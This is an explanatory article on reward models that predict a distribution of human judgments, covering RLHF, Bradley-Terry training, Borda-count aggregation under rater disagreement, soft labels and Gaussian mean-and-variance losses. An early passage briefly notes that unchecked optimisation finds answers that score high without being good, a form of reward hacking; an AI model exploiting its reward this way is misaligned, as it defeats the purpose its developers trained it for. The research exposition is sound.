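# Reward models that predict a distribution of human judgments

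## What is a reward model, and why predict a distribution instead of a score?

A reward model learns from human judgments to score the answers of a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It takes a prompt (a user's question or instruction) and an answer, and outputs a number, which should be higher for answers people like more. Developers use these scores to train the language model further or to pick the best of several answers.

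A distributional reward model outputs a probability distribution over scores for each answer instead of a single score. The spread of the distribution should show how much people's judgments of the answer differ. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) introduced a family of such models in *Distributional Preference Learning* because the judgments used to train a reward model often conflict, and a single score can't represent that conflict.

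### How human judgments train a language model

The usual procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, mostly by having it imitate good example answers. They then collect people's judgments of the model's own answers and fit a reward model to those judgments. Finally, they use the language model to generate answers to many prompts, score each answer with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

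The middle step exists because good example answers are expensive and qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct wording to imitate. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) also point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

RLHF is now only one part of this later training, which Lambert describes as also including instruction tuning and a newer method that rewards a model only when a check confirms its answer, as with a sum or a piece of code that has to run. Most everyday requests can't be checked this way. For those, developers still depend on reward models that learn from people, as Wang, He and colleagues (2026) note in *Diffusion Reward Models*.

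The people who judge the answers, called raters, do so in one of two ways. In a pairwise comparison, a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such judgments. Someone asked who the South African president was. One language model answered Jacob Zuma, another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the rater preferred the second answer. In an absolute rating, the rater sees a single answer and places it on a fixed scale, such as the 0 to 4 scale for helpfulness in the HelpSteer2 dataset. A rating indicates how good an answer is on its own, while a comparison shows only which of two answers the rater preferred, though some datasets also ask by how much.

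### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models learn from comparisons, and they need a rule that connects a rater's choice to a pair of scores. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model. It makes the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depend on the difference between their scores, $r(A)$ and $r(B)$:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 0.5, and the formula gives a chance of about 62 percent that a rater prefers A. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a difference of 3 gives 95 percent.

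In training, the developers know which answer each rater chose, and they use the formula to find the scores that make those choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. With the scores above, a rater who picks A adds 0.47 and a rater who picks B adds 0.97. If 62 of 100 raters pick A, the total penalty is smallest when A's score is about 0.5 higher than B's, so training moves the scores toward that difference. A score of 1.0 means nothing by itself, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores and would stay the same if 10 were added to every score.

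Then comes the optimization of the language model against these scores. No reward model is perfect, and if the optimization runs unchecked it tends to turn up answers that score high without being good. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

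Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, $\pi$ the language model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the same model before this training began. The first term is the average score of the model's answers. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

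The divergence is the natural logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new probability and its old one, averaged over the answers the new model would write. An unchanged model has a divergence of zero. A model that used to give two answers equally often and now gives one of them 90 percent of the time has a divergence of 0.37. The penalty for each unit of divergence is $\beta$.

The effect of the penalty's weight, $\beta$, can be calculated exactly. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best attainable model multiplies the old probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Take A and B again, and suppose they are the only possible answers and equally probable at the start. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model gives A 62 percent of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gives A more than 99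 percent of the time. A modest lead in score can thus become near certainty, and nothing about A other than its score affects the result.

### Hidden context

Raters comparing the same two answers often choose differently. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to hidden context, which they define as anything that affects a rater's judgment but isn't in the reward model's input. Their definition covers four sources.

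The most obvious reason to predict a distribution is that raters differ. Datasets usually pool many people's judgments without names, so the reward model cannot connect a choice to the person who made it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Students from poor families want to hear about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college, while students from richer families would rather read about something else. The data doesn't include the students' incomes, so the model cannot separate the two groups.

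Raters may also work to different objectives. For HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from the AI company Anthropic, raters judged half of the comparisons by which answer was more helpful and half by which was less harmful. A single reward model trained on both halves without labels isn't given the objective behind each comparison. A third source is information that the rater has and the model lacks. For example, preferences might shift with the day of the week or the month, but the dataset has no dates. The last source is noise in the choice itself, since the same person does not always make the same choice when asked twice.

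The value of an answer $a$ now depends on the hidden context $z$, so we write it as $u(a, z)$ rather than $u(a)$. An ordinary reward model has to combine the values for all $z$ into one number per answer, and Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that it does so by a voting rule, the Borda count. A distributional reward model tries to estimate the whole range of values that $u(a, z)$ takes as $z$ varies.

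### An answer that half the raters love

Suppose ten raters score an answer from 0 to 4, and five give it a 4 while the other five give it a 0. The mean is 2. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 4, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 2. If all ten raters give a second, dull answer a 2, its mean is also 2, but its variance is zero. A reward model that outputs only the mean gives both answers the same score.

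The 0.1-quantile of a distribution of ratings is the lowest score that at least a tenth of the ratings fall at or below. It is 2 for the dull answer and 0 for the divisive one, because far more than a tenth of the raters gave the divisive answer the lowest mark. A lower quantile, such as the 0.1- or 0.01-quantile, therefore indicates how bad the answer looks to those who like it least.

The divisive answer's scores also form two peaks, at 0 and 4, with nothing in between, so the mean, 2, is a score that nobody gave. A normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 2 and standard deviation 2 would have the right spread, but it would peak at that score.

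Real ratings look like this fairly often. Wang and colleagues examined the part of HelpSteer2 that keeps several ratings of each answer. The highest and lowest helpfulness ratings were at least two points apart for 43 percent of the answers, and 24 percent had both low and high ratings. In MultiPref, a dataset with several comparisons of each pair, raters took opposite sides on which answer was better overall for 46 percent of the pairs. These counts somewhat overstate the real conflict, since one careless rater is enough for an answer or pair to be counted. The counts also depend heavily on what raters are asked to judge. When the MultiPref raters judged harmlessness, they agreed completely on 87 percent of the pairs.

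### Disagreement and ignorance

A wide distribution can have two causes. One is disagreement among raters, which would remain however much data the model had. This is a form of aleatoric uncertainty, the statistical term for randomness in the data themselves.

Epistemic uncertainty is the model's own ignorance, which comes from limited data or training. More data could reduce it.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) shows how one might measure epistemic uncertainty and disagreement separately. It measures epistemic uncertainty by the spread of estimates from several neural networks that estimate the same value, and disagreement by the spread of several human scores of the same item. Siththaranjan and colleagues want their distributions to capture disagreement, and they state that the spread need not vanish even with infinite data. That is what the model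 aims to capture, but a network trained on few examples can get the width of a distribution wrong, just as it can get the mean wrong.

### Thurstone's noisy judges

The idea that an item has a distribution of values is much older than language models. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone set out a theory of how people compare things such as weights, shades of grey and samples of handwriting. He noted that the same observer gives different verdicts on the same pair on different occasions. He therefore treated each impression an item makes as a random draw from a normal distribution around the item's usual value. In his theory, an observer comparing two items picks the one with the higher draw.

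Thurstone gave each item its own standard deviation, which is large for an ambiguous item that strikes the same observer very differently from one occasion to the next. As a shortcut, he allowed all items to share one standard deviation, but he recommended this only for "rather coarse scaling". He was also wary of moving from one observer to many. He thought the normal curve was a safe assumption for a group of judges "if the group is not split in some curious way". The answer that half the raters love does split the group.

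The Bradley-Terry model closely resembles Thurstone's shortcut. Zeng and colleagues derive it by adding random noise to each answer's score and choosing the answer with the higher total. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proves that Bradley-Terry is the special case of a distributional reward model in which every answer's distribution has this same shape. An ordinary reward model therefore already implies a spread, but it is the same for every answer. A distributional model can let the spread differ between answers, as Thurstone's original model did. For example, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares Bradley-Terry reward models with one that predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each answer.

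### What a predicted spread could be good for

Researchers hope to use the spread of the predicted distribution to find contested answers, where raters hold opposing judgments that are not just mistakes. Collecting ten opinions on every answer is expensive. A model that could predict where raters would disagree would let developers inspect those cases themselves, which Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend doing before deploying a language model.

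Researchers also hope the spread will show when to distrust a score. Wang and colleagues tested this by drawing many scores for each of two answers from their model's distributions and counting how often one answer scored higher than the other. A split near half and half meant that the model could not reliably separate them. When they set aside the 30 percent of comparisons with the least clear results on one benchmark, the model's accuracy at picking the more helpful answer rose from 81 to 88 percent on the rest. On a set of tasks where answers are right or wrong, the same step raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average. The test does not show why two distributions overlap, which matters for uses such as choosing which answers to send to raters next. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring epistemic uncertainty, lists this as one of the main applications. Extra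 labels help when the overlap comes from gaps in what the model has learned, but they mostly confirm the disagreement when people simply disagree.

The most ambitious use is to steer a language model away from answers that some people judge very bad, even when the average judgment is good. Siththaranjan and colleagues do this by maximizing a lower quantile of the distribution instead of the mean. Suppose a distributional model predicts a normal distribution for each of two answers, with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0 for A, and a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 for B. A has the higher mean, but its 0.01-quantile, the score with 1 percent of the distribution below it, is about −1.33, compared with 0.03 for B. A language model trained to maximize that quantile would learn to prefer B.

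## What does an ordinary reward model do when people disagree?

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when raters disagree, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning a comparison with the other answers. The name comes from a voting rule in which each voter ranks all the candidates and gives each candidate one point for every rival ranked lower.

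*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a small example with five people and three colours. Two people prefer red to green and green to blue. The other three prefer blue to red and red to green. If a colour gets one point each time a person prefers it to another colour, red gets 7 points (five against green and two against blue), blue gets 6 and green gets 2. A reward model trained on these people's comparisons would also give red the highest score, even though three of the five people like blue best.

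### Why training leads to the Borda count

Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of raters who prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$, and count an answer against itself as one half. With $n$ answers, the Borda count is

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_b p(a,b)$$

Suppose that raters compare all pairs equally often, that the data are unlimited, and that the model can give any score to any answer. Training looks for the scores with the smallest total penalty. At that minimum, the derivative of the penalty with respect to each answer's score is zero, which works out to

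$$\sum_b \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = \sum_b p(a,b) \quad \text{for every answer } a$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for $a$ if it is compared with every answer once. The right side is the number of wins $a$ actually gets on average, which is $n$ times its Borda count. Training therefore makes each answer's predicted total correct, though predictions for individual pairs may still be wrong.

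An answer with score $t$ has $\sum_b \sigma(t-r(b))$ predicted wins. This sum rises with $t$ and is the same function for every answer, so the answer with more actual wins must have the higher score. Developers sometimes include a small penalty on large scores, which adds another term that rises with $t$ to the sum and leaves the order unchanged.

*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) points out, in its own version of the proof, that the assumption of equal comparisons matters. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60 percent of raters prefer answer X to Y, 60 percent prefer X to Z, and 90 percent prefer Y to Z. If raters compare all pairs equally often, Y wins 65 percent of its comparisons and X wins 60 percent, so Y gets the higher score. But if they compare X with Y more than one and a half times as often as they compare either with Z, X scores higher. The same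 opinions can therefore produce different rankings, depending on how often developers show raters each pair.

### When the ranking matches average utility

One natural way to merge conflicting judgments is to average them. The expected utility of an answer $a$ is its value $u(a,z)$ averaged over $z$, which stands for the rater and any other hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by expected utility when disagreement looks the same for every answer. This means that each rater's value for an answer equals the answer's average plus a random deviation, and that the deviations are independent and have the same distribution for all answers. That distribution can be normal or uniform, for example.

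Contested answers break this condition because raters differ more about them than about others. In the earlier example, answers A and B have means of 1.0 and 0.5 and standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.2. Suppose they are compared with each other and with five mediocre answers, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and that all the distributions are normal and independent. A beats B in 69 percent of comparisons. But A beats a mediocre answer only 84 percent of the time, because some raters dislike A, while B does so 96 percent of the time. Overall, B wins 85 percent of its comparisons and A wins 81 percent, so an ordinary reward model gives B the higher score. If the five other answers were excellent, with a mean of 2.0, A would score higher than B, because the raters who like A most would still prefer it to an excellent answer. Disagreement about an answer can therefore lower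 or raise its score from an ordinary reward model, depending on which answers it is compared with.

Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theory in a simulation where the alternatives are the numbers from 0 to 1. Each number below 0.8 is worth its own value to every rater. Each number from 0.8 up is worth twice its value to half the raters and nothing to the rest. Expected utility therefore rises steadily from 0 to 1, but the Borda count drops at 0.8 from about 0.9 to 0.45. The number 1 has the highest expected utility, yet its Borda count is the same as that of the number 0.45. The scores of an ordinary reward model trained on comparisons between these numbers closely followed the Borda count.

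An answer's Borda count can also be written as an average over raters, where each rater contributes the share of all answers they like less than this one, with ties counting half. A rater who finds the answer slightly better than the rest contributes the same amount as one who finds it far better. Strength of preference matters only if it moves an answer past others in a rater's ranking.

### No method can always recover the average

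A better training method can't fully solve this problem, because comparisons may not contain the information needed. The proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues uses two imaginary populations in which everyone values one answer at 0. In the first population, half the people value a second answer at 3 and half at −1, for an average of 1. In the second, half value it at 1 and half at −3, for an average of −1. In both populations, half the people prefer each answer. Any method that always produces the same ranking from the same data must therefore rank the answers the same way for both, so it will be wrong about which answer has the higher average in at least one population, however many comparisons it is given.

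Real raters are less consistent than the people in this proof. Someone with a weak preference will sometimes choose the other answer, so the inconsistency carries some information about how strong preferences are. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) studied how much this helps in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. In their model, each user chooses by a personal Bradley-Terry rule. Utilities lie between 0 and 1 and are multiplied by a number $\gamma$, which sets how reliably users pick what they prefer. If each user makes only one comparison, every method has a worst case in which the best possible average utility is at least about $\gamma/2$ times what the method achieves. At $\gamma = 5$, where a user picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99 percent of the time, that factor is about 2.5. For ordinary RLHF, the worst-case factor is roughly $\gamma$ or more, and it can grow exponentially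 with $\gamma$ when the language model has to stay close to its starting point. These worst-case factors don't indicate how much utility is lost on a typical dataset.

### A grant that a fifth of the users need

The college-admissions chatbot shows how large the loss could be. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that perhaps 80 percent of its users come from richer families. The utilities here are invented for illustration. Suppose that information about the Pell Grant costs each of these users 0.1, since they have to read past it, and gives each of the other 20 percent a gain of 10, since they learn how to pay for college. The average effect is a clear gain:

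$$0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 0.1 = 1.92$$

In a comparison, though, 80 of 100 users prefer the answer without the grant. The Bradley-Terry formula therefore scores the answer with the grant 1.39 lower. The gap would be the same if the poorer students gained 1,000 instead of 10.

Optimizing the language model can then amplify the majority's preference. Suppose the model has only two possible answers, one that mentions the grant and one that doesn't, and starts out giving each half the time. With a penalty weight of $\beta = 1$, it ends up mentioning the grant in 20 percent of its answers, the same as the share of users who want it. With $\beta = 0.1$, it mentions the grant in about one in a million answers.

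It isn't obvious that developers should maximize the average instead. To calculate the 1.92, we had to put one student's 10 and another's 0.1 on the same scale, and people may not use rating scales in the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if people did, fitting scores to ratings by least squares would recover the average. They also warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. With other content in place of the grant, the same arithmetic would favour an answer that a fifth of users love for bad reasons. The Borda count at least limits how much the strength of any one person's preference can affect the result.

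However, it gives people a reason to lie. In the colour example, the three people who like blue best really prefer red to green. If two of them claim to prefer green to red, red drops from 7 points to 5, and blue wins with 6. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters could influence a reward model in the same way, by ranking a strong rival below answers they actually like less. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that contributors can influence the result by choosing which comparisons to provide. A paid rater who sees a few random pairs has little opportunity for this, but an organized group sending feedback to a public chatbot would have more.

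Once a model predicts the share of raters who prefer each answer in a pair, developers can apply voting rules other than the Borda count to those shares. The Copeland rule, for instance, scores each answer by the number of other answers it beats by a majority, minus the number it loses to. This rule would pick blue in the colour example, but it would still reject the grant information, which loses its only comparison 80 to 20.

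### What trained reward models do with contested pairs

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons of the same answers, but a real reward model has to score answers it has never seen. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how decisively such models choose when raters disagree. They used MultiPref, where four raters compared each pair of answers, and HelpSteer2, where three to five raters scored each answer on a five-point scale. All their reward models started from Meta's language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained one version on a single combined label for each example, such as the majority's choice, and another on every rater's label separately. They tested the models on 500 held-out pairs per dataset, although their results table lists 576 for HelpSteer2.

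For the Bradley-Terry models, the table below gives the average probability that the model assigned to the answer it scored higher, where 0.5 means no preference. The regression models predict ratings directly, so their columns give the average difference between the two predicted ratings. In an agreed pair, no rater opposed the majority's choice. In an agreed tie, most raters called the answers equal. In a contested pair, raters chose opposite answers and at least one preference was more than slight. In a strongly contested pair, raters on both sides had significant preferences.

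| Type of pair | MultiPref pairs | Bradley-Terry, majority | Bradley-Terry, all labels | HelpSteer2 pairs | Bradley-Terry, majority | Bradley-Terry, all labels | Regression, combined | Regression, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 127 | 0.786 | 0.669 | 298 | 0.751 | 0.718 | 0.811 | 0.676 |
| Agreed tie | 141 | 0.663 | 0.580 | 117 | 0.673 | 0.631 | 0.412 | 0.340 |
| Contested | 178 | 0.798 | 0.663 | 147 | 0.722 | 0.678 | 0.706 | 0.573 |
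| Strongly contested | 74 | 0.820 | 0.690 | 69 | 0.731 | 0.694 | 0.834 | 0.692 |
| All | 500 | 0.762 | 0.647 | 576 | 0.725 | 0.688 | 0.683 | 0.565 |

On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels was slightly more decisive about contested pairs (0.798) than about agreed ones (0.786). It was much less decisive about ties, so it had learned to recognize answers of similar quality but didn't treat contested pairs that way. On HelpSteer2, the models were somewhat less decisive about contested pairs than about agreed ones, but the contested pairs were still closer to the agreed pairs than to the ties. In every column, strongly contested pairs got larger gaps than contested pairs in general.

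Training on all the labels made the models less decisive about both agreed and contested pairs. On MultiPref, the probability fell by 0.117 for agreed pairs and by 0.135 for contested ones, which left the two types with almost the same probability. Zhang and colleagues also asked a language model to judge the same kinds of pairs directly. On MultiPref, it named a winner about as often in agreed pairs (73.1 percent) as in contested ones (73.8 percent).

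These figures are limited because the strongly contested groups are small and, with four raters per pair, some of the agreement is luck. If 60 percent of people prefer an answer, all four raters will still choose the same side about 16 percent of the time. Also, 0.663 is not necessarily too decisive for a contested pair, because some of these pairs split three to one, and a perfect model of that split would predict 0.75. More seriously, the model was about equally decisive when the raters agreed, so its score gaps give little indication of which pairs are contested.

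### Soft labels and smaller gaps

Defenders of single scores have a good reply, which is to train on soft labels. A soft label is the share of raters who preferred one answer, so a three-to-one vote becomes 0.75 instead of a win. For a pair with soft label $p$, the Bradley-Terry penalty is smallest when

$$r(a)-r(b) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The penalty is lowest at a score gap of 2.20 for a label of 0.9, 1.10 for a label of 0.75, and zero for a label of 0.5. A majority label counts as $p = 1$ however close the vote was, so a larger gap always lowers the penalty. Soft labels let a model with one score per answer represent a divided vote with a smaller gap, and training a language model on those scores pushes it less strongly away from the minority's answer.

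*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* found this shrinkage in Bradley-Terry models, which had smaller gaps when trained on soft labels than when trained on majority labels. For models trained on MultiPref and tested on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, soft labels raised accuracy from 57.1 to 59.3 percent. They also lowered the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, from 0.295 to 0.236. Always predicting 50 percent would have scored 0.25, better than the model trained on majority labels. On another benchmark, RewardBench, soft labels lowered accuracy from 75.9 to 71.7 percent.

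The experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes close to testing this reply. The Bradley-Terry penalty for a soft label of 0.75 equals the average penalty for four separate votes split three to one, so training on every rater's label is the same as training on soft labels, apart from how ties are handled and how much weight each pair gets. This training shrank the gaps for agreed pairs almost as much as for contested ones. The formula sets the ideal gap for a pair whose votes were in the training data, but for a new pair the network has to predict from the text how people would vote. These networks apparently couldn't do that well enough to separate agreed pairs from contested ones.

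Even if a reward model predicts votes perfectly, the gap between its scores can't show whether an even split comes from indifference or strong disagreement. Suppose that two answers differ only in a comma and raters choose between them at random. The vote is 50 to 50, and the right gap is zero. The vote and the gap are the same when raters compare the answer that half of them give a 4 and half give a 0 with the dull answer that everyone gives a 2, though in this case everyone has a strong opinion. The penalty depends only on the vote and the gap, so no amount of training will make the gap differ between the two cases. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) makes the more general point that, in data without rater identities, infinitely many different mixtures of individual preferences can produce the same vote shares.

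Some datasets do record the difference. MultiPref raters could call a tie or say that one answer was significantly better, but the standard Bradley-Terry penalty does not account for either. Comparisons with other answers can also reveal the difference. If everyone gives one answer a 3 and another a 1, the divisive answer beats each of them half the time, while the dull answer never beats the first and always beats the second. An ordinary reward model cannot reproduce this pattern, because it gives two answers with the same score the same chance of beating any third answer.

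## How does a mean-and-variance model learn a spread from comparisons?

A mean-and-variance model outputs a normal distribution for each answer, but raters only say which of two answers they prefer. The model has to infer the spread from choices that a single score per answer can't fit. In the running example, A usually beats B, but B beats mediocre answers more often than A does. Bradley-Terry scores can't fit both facts, but a wide distribution for A can.

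### From an answer to two numbers

Siththaranjan and colleagues started from Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. Such a model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and its last layer converts the list into probabilities for the next word. They replaced that layer with one that has two outputs, $f_1$ and $f_2$, and computed the mean and standard deviation from them:

$$\mu = f_1, \qquad \sigma = \log\left(1 + e^{f_2}\right)$$

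The second formula, called softplus, keeps the standard deviation positive even though $f_2$ can be any number. An $f_2$ of 0 gives a standard deviation of 0.69, and an $f_2$ of −5 gives about 0.007.

Other versions differ in small ways. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* applies softplus to get the variance instead of the standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues take the absolute value of the output and add 0.1, so the standard deviation is at least 0.1. This floor helps because a model with tiny spreads assigns nearly all the probability to one outcome of each comparison, and a single contrary choice then adds a very large penalty.

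### The Gaussian loss

The model treats a comparison as a contest between two random draws, one from each answer's distribution, and the higher draw wins. If the draws are independent, their difference also follows a normal distribution. Its mean is the difference between the two means, and its variance is the sum of the two variances. The chance that A wins is the chance that this difference is above zero:

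$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. For A and B, the gap between the means is 0.5 and the combined spread is $\sqrt{1.0^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 1.02$, so the probability is $\Phi(0.5/1.02) \approx 0.69$.

The penalty is calculated as in Bradley-Terry training, so a rater who picks A adds 0.37 and a rater who picks B adds 1.16. A soft label weights each penalty by the share of raters who made that choice.

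### What a surprising choice changes

When a person chooses answer B and the model gave that choice a low probability, training can reduce the penalty in two ways. It can raise B's mean relative to the other answer's, or it can widen a distribution, which makes the choice more probable without changing which answer is better on average.

The gradients show how strongly the loss pulls in each direction. Let $s$ be the combined spread, $\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}$, and let $z = (\mu_A - \mu_B)/s$ be the gap measured in units of that spread. If the rater picks B, the penalty is $L = -\log \Phi(-z)$, and its derivatives for A are

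$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mu_A} = \frac{h}{s}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \sigma_A} = -\frac{h\,z\,\sigma_A}{s^2}, \qquad h = \frac{\varphi(z)}{\Phi(-z)}$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve. Training moves each quantity against its derivative. The table gives the resulting pulls for the running example, before the learning rate scales them down.

| Rater picks | Penalty | Mean of A | Mean of B | Standard deviation of A | Standard deviation of B |
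|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.37 | +0.50 | −0.50 | −0.24 | −0.05 |
| B | 1.16 | −1.11 | +1.11 | +0.53 | +0.11 |

When a rater picks B, training moves the two means closer together and widens both distributions. A choice of A has the opposite, smaller effect, and the two effects cancel if 69 percent of raters pick A. Most of the widening goes to A because the derivative for each answer is proportional to its current standard deviation. Softplus adds to this difference, since its slope is 0.63 at a standard deviation of 1.0 but only 0.18 at 0.2. A distribution that has become narrow therefore widens slowly.

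The relative sizes of the changes to the means and spreads depend on how surprising the choice is. Suppose two answers have equal spreads and the gap between their means is three times the combined spread. The model then gives the lower-mean answer about a 0.1 percent chance of being chosen. If a rater picks it anyway, the gradient for each standard deviation is about twice the gradient for each mean. The overall gradient is also much larger than in Bradley-Terry training, where the derivative with respect to the score gap never exceeds 1. Here $h$ is about 3.3, and it grows with the gap. A careless click on an easy comparison can therefore widen the distributions considerably.

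When the two means are equal, $z$ is zero and so is the gradient for the standard deviations. Comparing the divisive answer from earlier with the dull one, which has the same average, therefore provides no direct information about either spread. The model has to learn the spread by comparing the divisive answer with clearly better or worse ones. Widening the spreads also can't raise the predicted chance that the answer with the lower mean wins above one half, so if most raters prefer that answer, the means have to change.

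### Why one pair is not enough

Suppose the model predicts that 69 percent of raters will pick A over B, but only 60 percent do. The model can match this result by shrinking the gap between the means from 0.5 to 0.26. It can also keep the means fixed and raise either A's standard deviation from 1.0 to 1.96 or B's from 0.2 to 1.70. All three changes give the same penalty, so comparisons of this pair alone can't show which one is right.

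Other comparisons narrow the choice. A beats the mediocre answers from earlier 84 percent of the time, and B beats them 96 percent of the time. In a Bradley-Terry model, an answer that scores above B must beat any third answer more often than B does. The mean-and-variance model can fit all three win rates by giving A a higher mean and a wider distribution than B.

Real datasets rarely contain such a neat set of comparisons, and many pairs have only one rater. The network has to learn that in comparisons involving a certain kind of answer, such as a blunt reply to a medical question, the answer with the lower mean often wins. It can then give a wide distribution to similar answers it has never seen. The spread also reflects raters' own inconsistency, which Siththaranjan and colleagues count as hidden context, so it doesn't measure only differences between people.

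Comparisons alone cannot determine the scale of the spread, however many there are, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. *From Clicks to Preference* (2025), which uses a Gaussian reward model to score the queries a chatbot suggests, adds a penalty that keeps the standard deviations close to 1. The penalty prevents the scale from drifting, but it also pulls the spreads of contested and uncontested suggestions toward the same value.

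### One rater judges both answers

The loss assumes that the two scores are independent draws, but in an actual comparison, one person judges both answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues' formula for how often $a$ beats $b$ reflects this by comparing $u(a,z)$ with $u(b,z)$ for the same hidden context $z$. Their loss, however, corresponds to comparing one rater's opinion of $a$ with another, randomly chosen rater's opinion of $b$. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* also treats the two scores as independent.

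Thurstone saw the problem in 1927. An observer in a generous mood, he wrote, may see more merit than usual in both of two handwriting samples, which makes the two impressions rise together. Contrast has the opposite effect, because one unusually fine sample can make the other look worse. His full law, printed in *Three Psychophysical Laws*, therefore includes a correlation $r$ between the two impressions:

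$$\mu_A - \mu_B = x_{AB}\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2r\sigma_A\sigma_B}$$

Here $x_{AB}$ is the number for which $\Phi(x_{AB})$ equals the share of judgments in favour of A. Setting $r$ to zero gives the formula behind the Gaussian loss. Thurstone simplified because, if every pair has its own correlation, each new pair adds an unknown along with its one observed share, and the equations have no unique solution. He thought zero was a safe assumption for complex items such as handwriting, where he expected contrast to be slight.

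Mosteller (1951), in *Remarks on the Method of Paired Comparisons*, showed that assuming zero correlation between answers is harmless if all answers have the same spread and every pair has the same correlation. The shared correlation then multiplies the spread of every difference by the same factor, which only changes the unit of the scale. This result does not cover a mean-and-variance model, which lets the spreads differ. Correlations between answers are also unlikely to be equal, since two versions of the same joke have more in common than a joke and a refusal.

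Raising the correlation between A's and B's scores from 0 to 0.8 only changes the predicted win rate from 69 to 72 percent, because B's distribution is so narrow. Correlation matters far more when both answers are contested. For example, suppose two essays defend the same political position, each with a standard deviation of 1.0, and the better-written one has a mean 0.5 higher. Readers who dislike the position dislike both essays, but nearly everyone prefers the better-written one. If the model draws the two scores independently, it predicts that only 64 percent will. To reach 99 percent without moving the means, training would have to shrink both standard deviations to about 0.15. Contested answers can therefore end up with narrow distributions if raters mostly compare them with similar answers.

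### The synthetic test

We can check the assumption exactly in the earlier simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues. In it, raters agree on the value of every number below 0.8. A number $a$ of 0.8 or more is worth $2az$, where the hidden context $z$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

In a comparison of 0.90 with 0.95, the values are 1.8 and 1.9 if $z$ is 1, so the larger number wins. If $z$ is 0, both values are 0, and the tie counts as half a win. Since $z$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the larger number wins 75 percent of the time.

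With independent draws, each number gets its own coin flip, so there are four equally likely cases. The larger number wins if both have value or if only it has value, and it loses if only the smaller has value. If neither has value, they tie, which counts as half a win. The larger number's win probability is therefore $0.25 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.625$, so even a model with exactly the right distribution for each number would predict 62.5 percent instead of 75.

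Assuming a normal shape adds a separate error. The true distributions have means of 0.90 and 0.95, and each standard deviation equals its mean. In the Gaussian formula, these values give a gap of 0.05 and a combined spread of 1.31, so the predicted win rate is only 51.5 percent. Using the true correlation of 1 raises the prediction to 84 percent, so correcting the independence assumption alone doesn't give the right answer either.

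Siththaranjan and colleagues report that, despite these errors, the trained distributional models correctly gave high-variance distributions to numbers above 0.8, where the coin matters.

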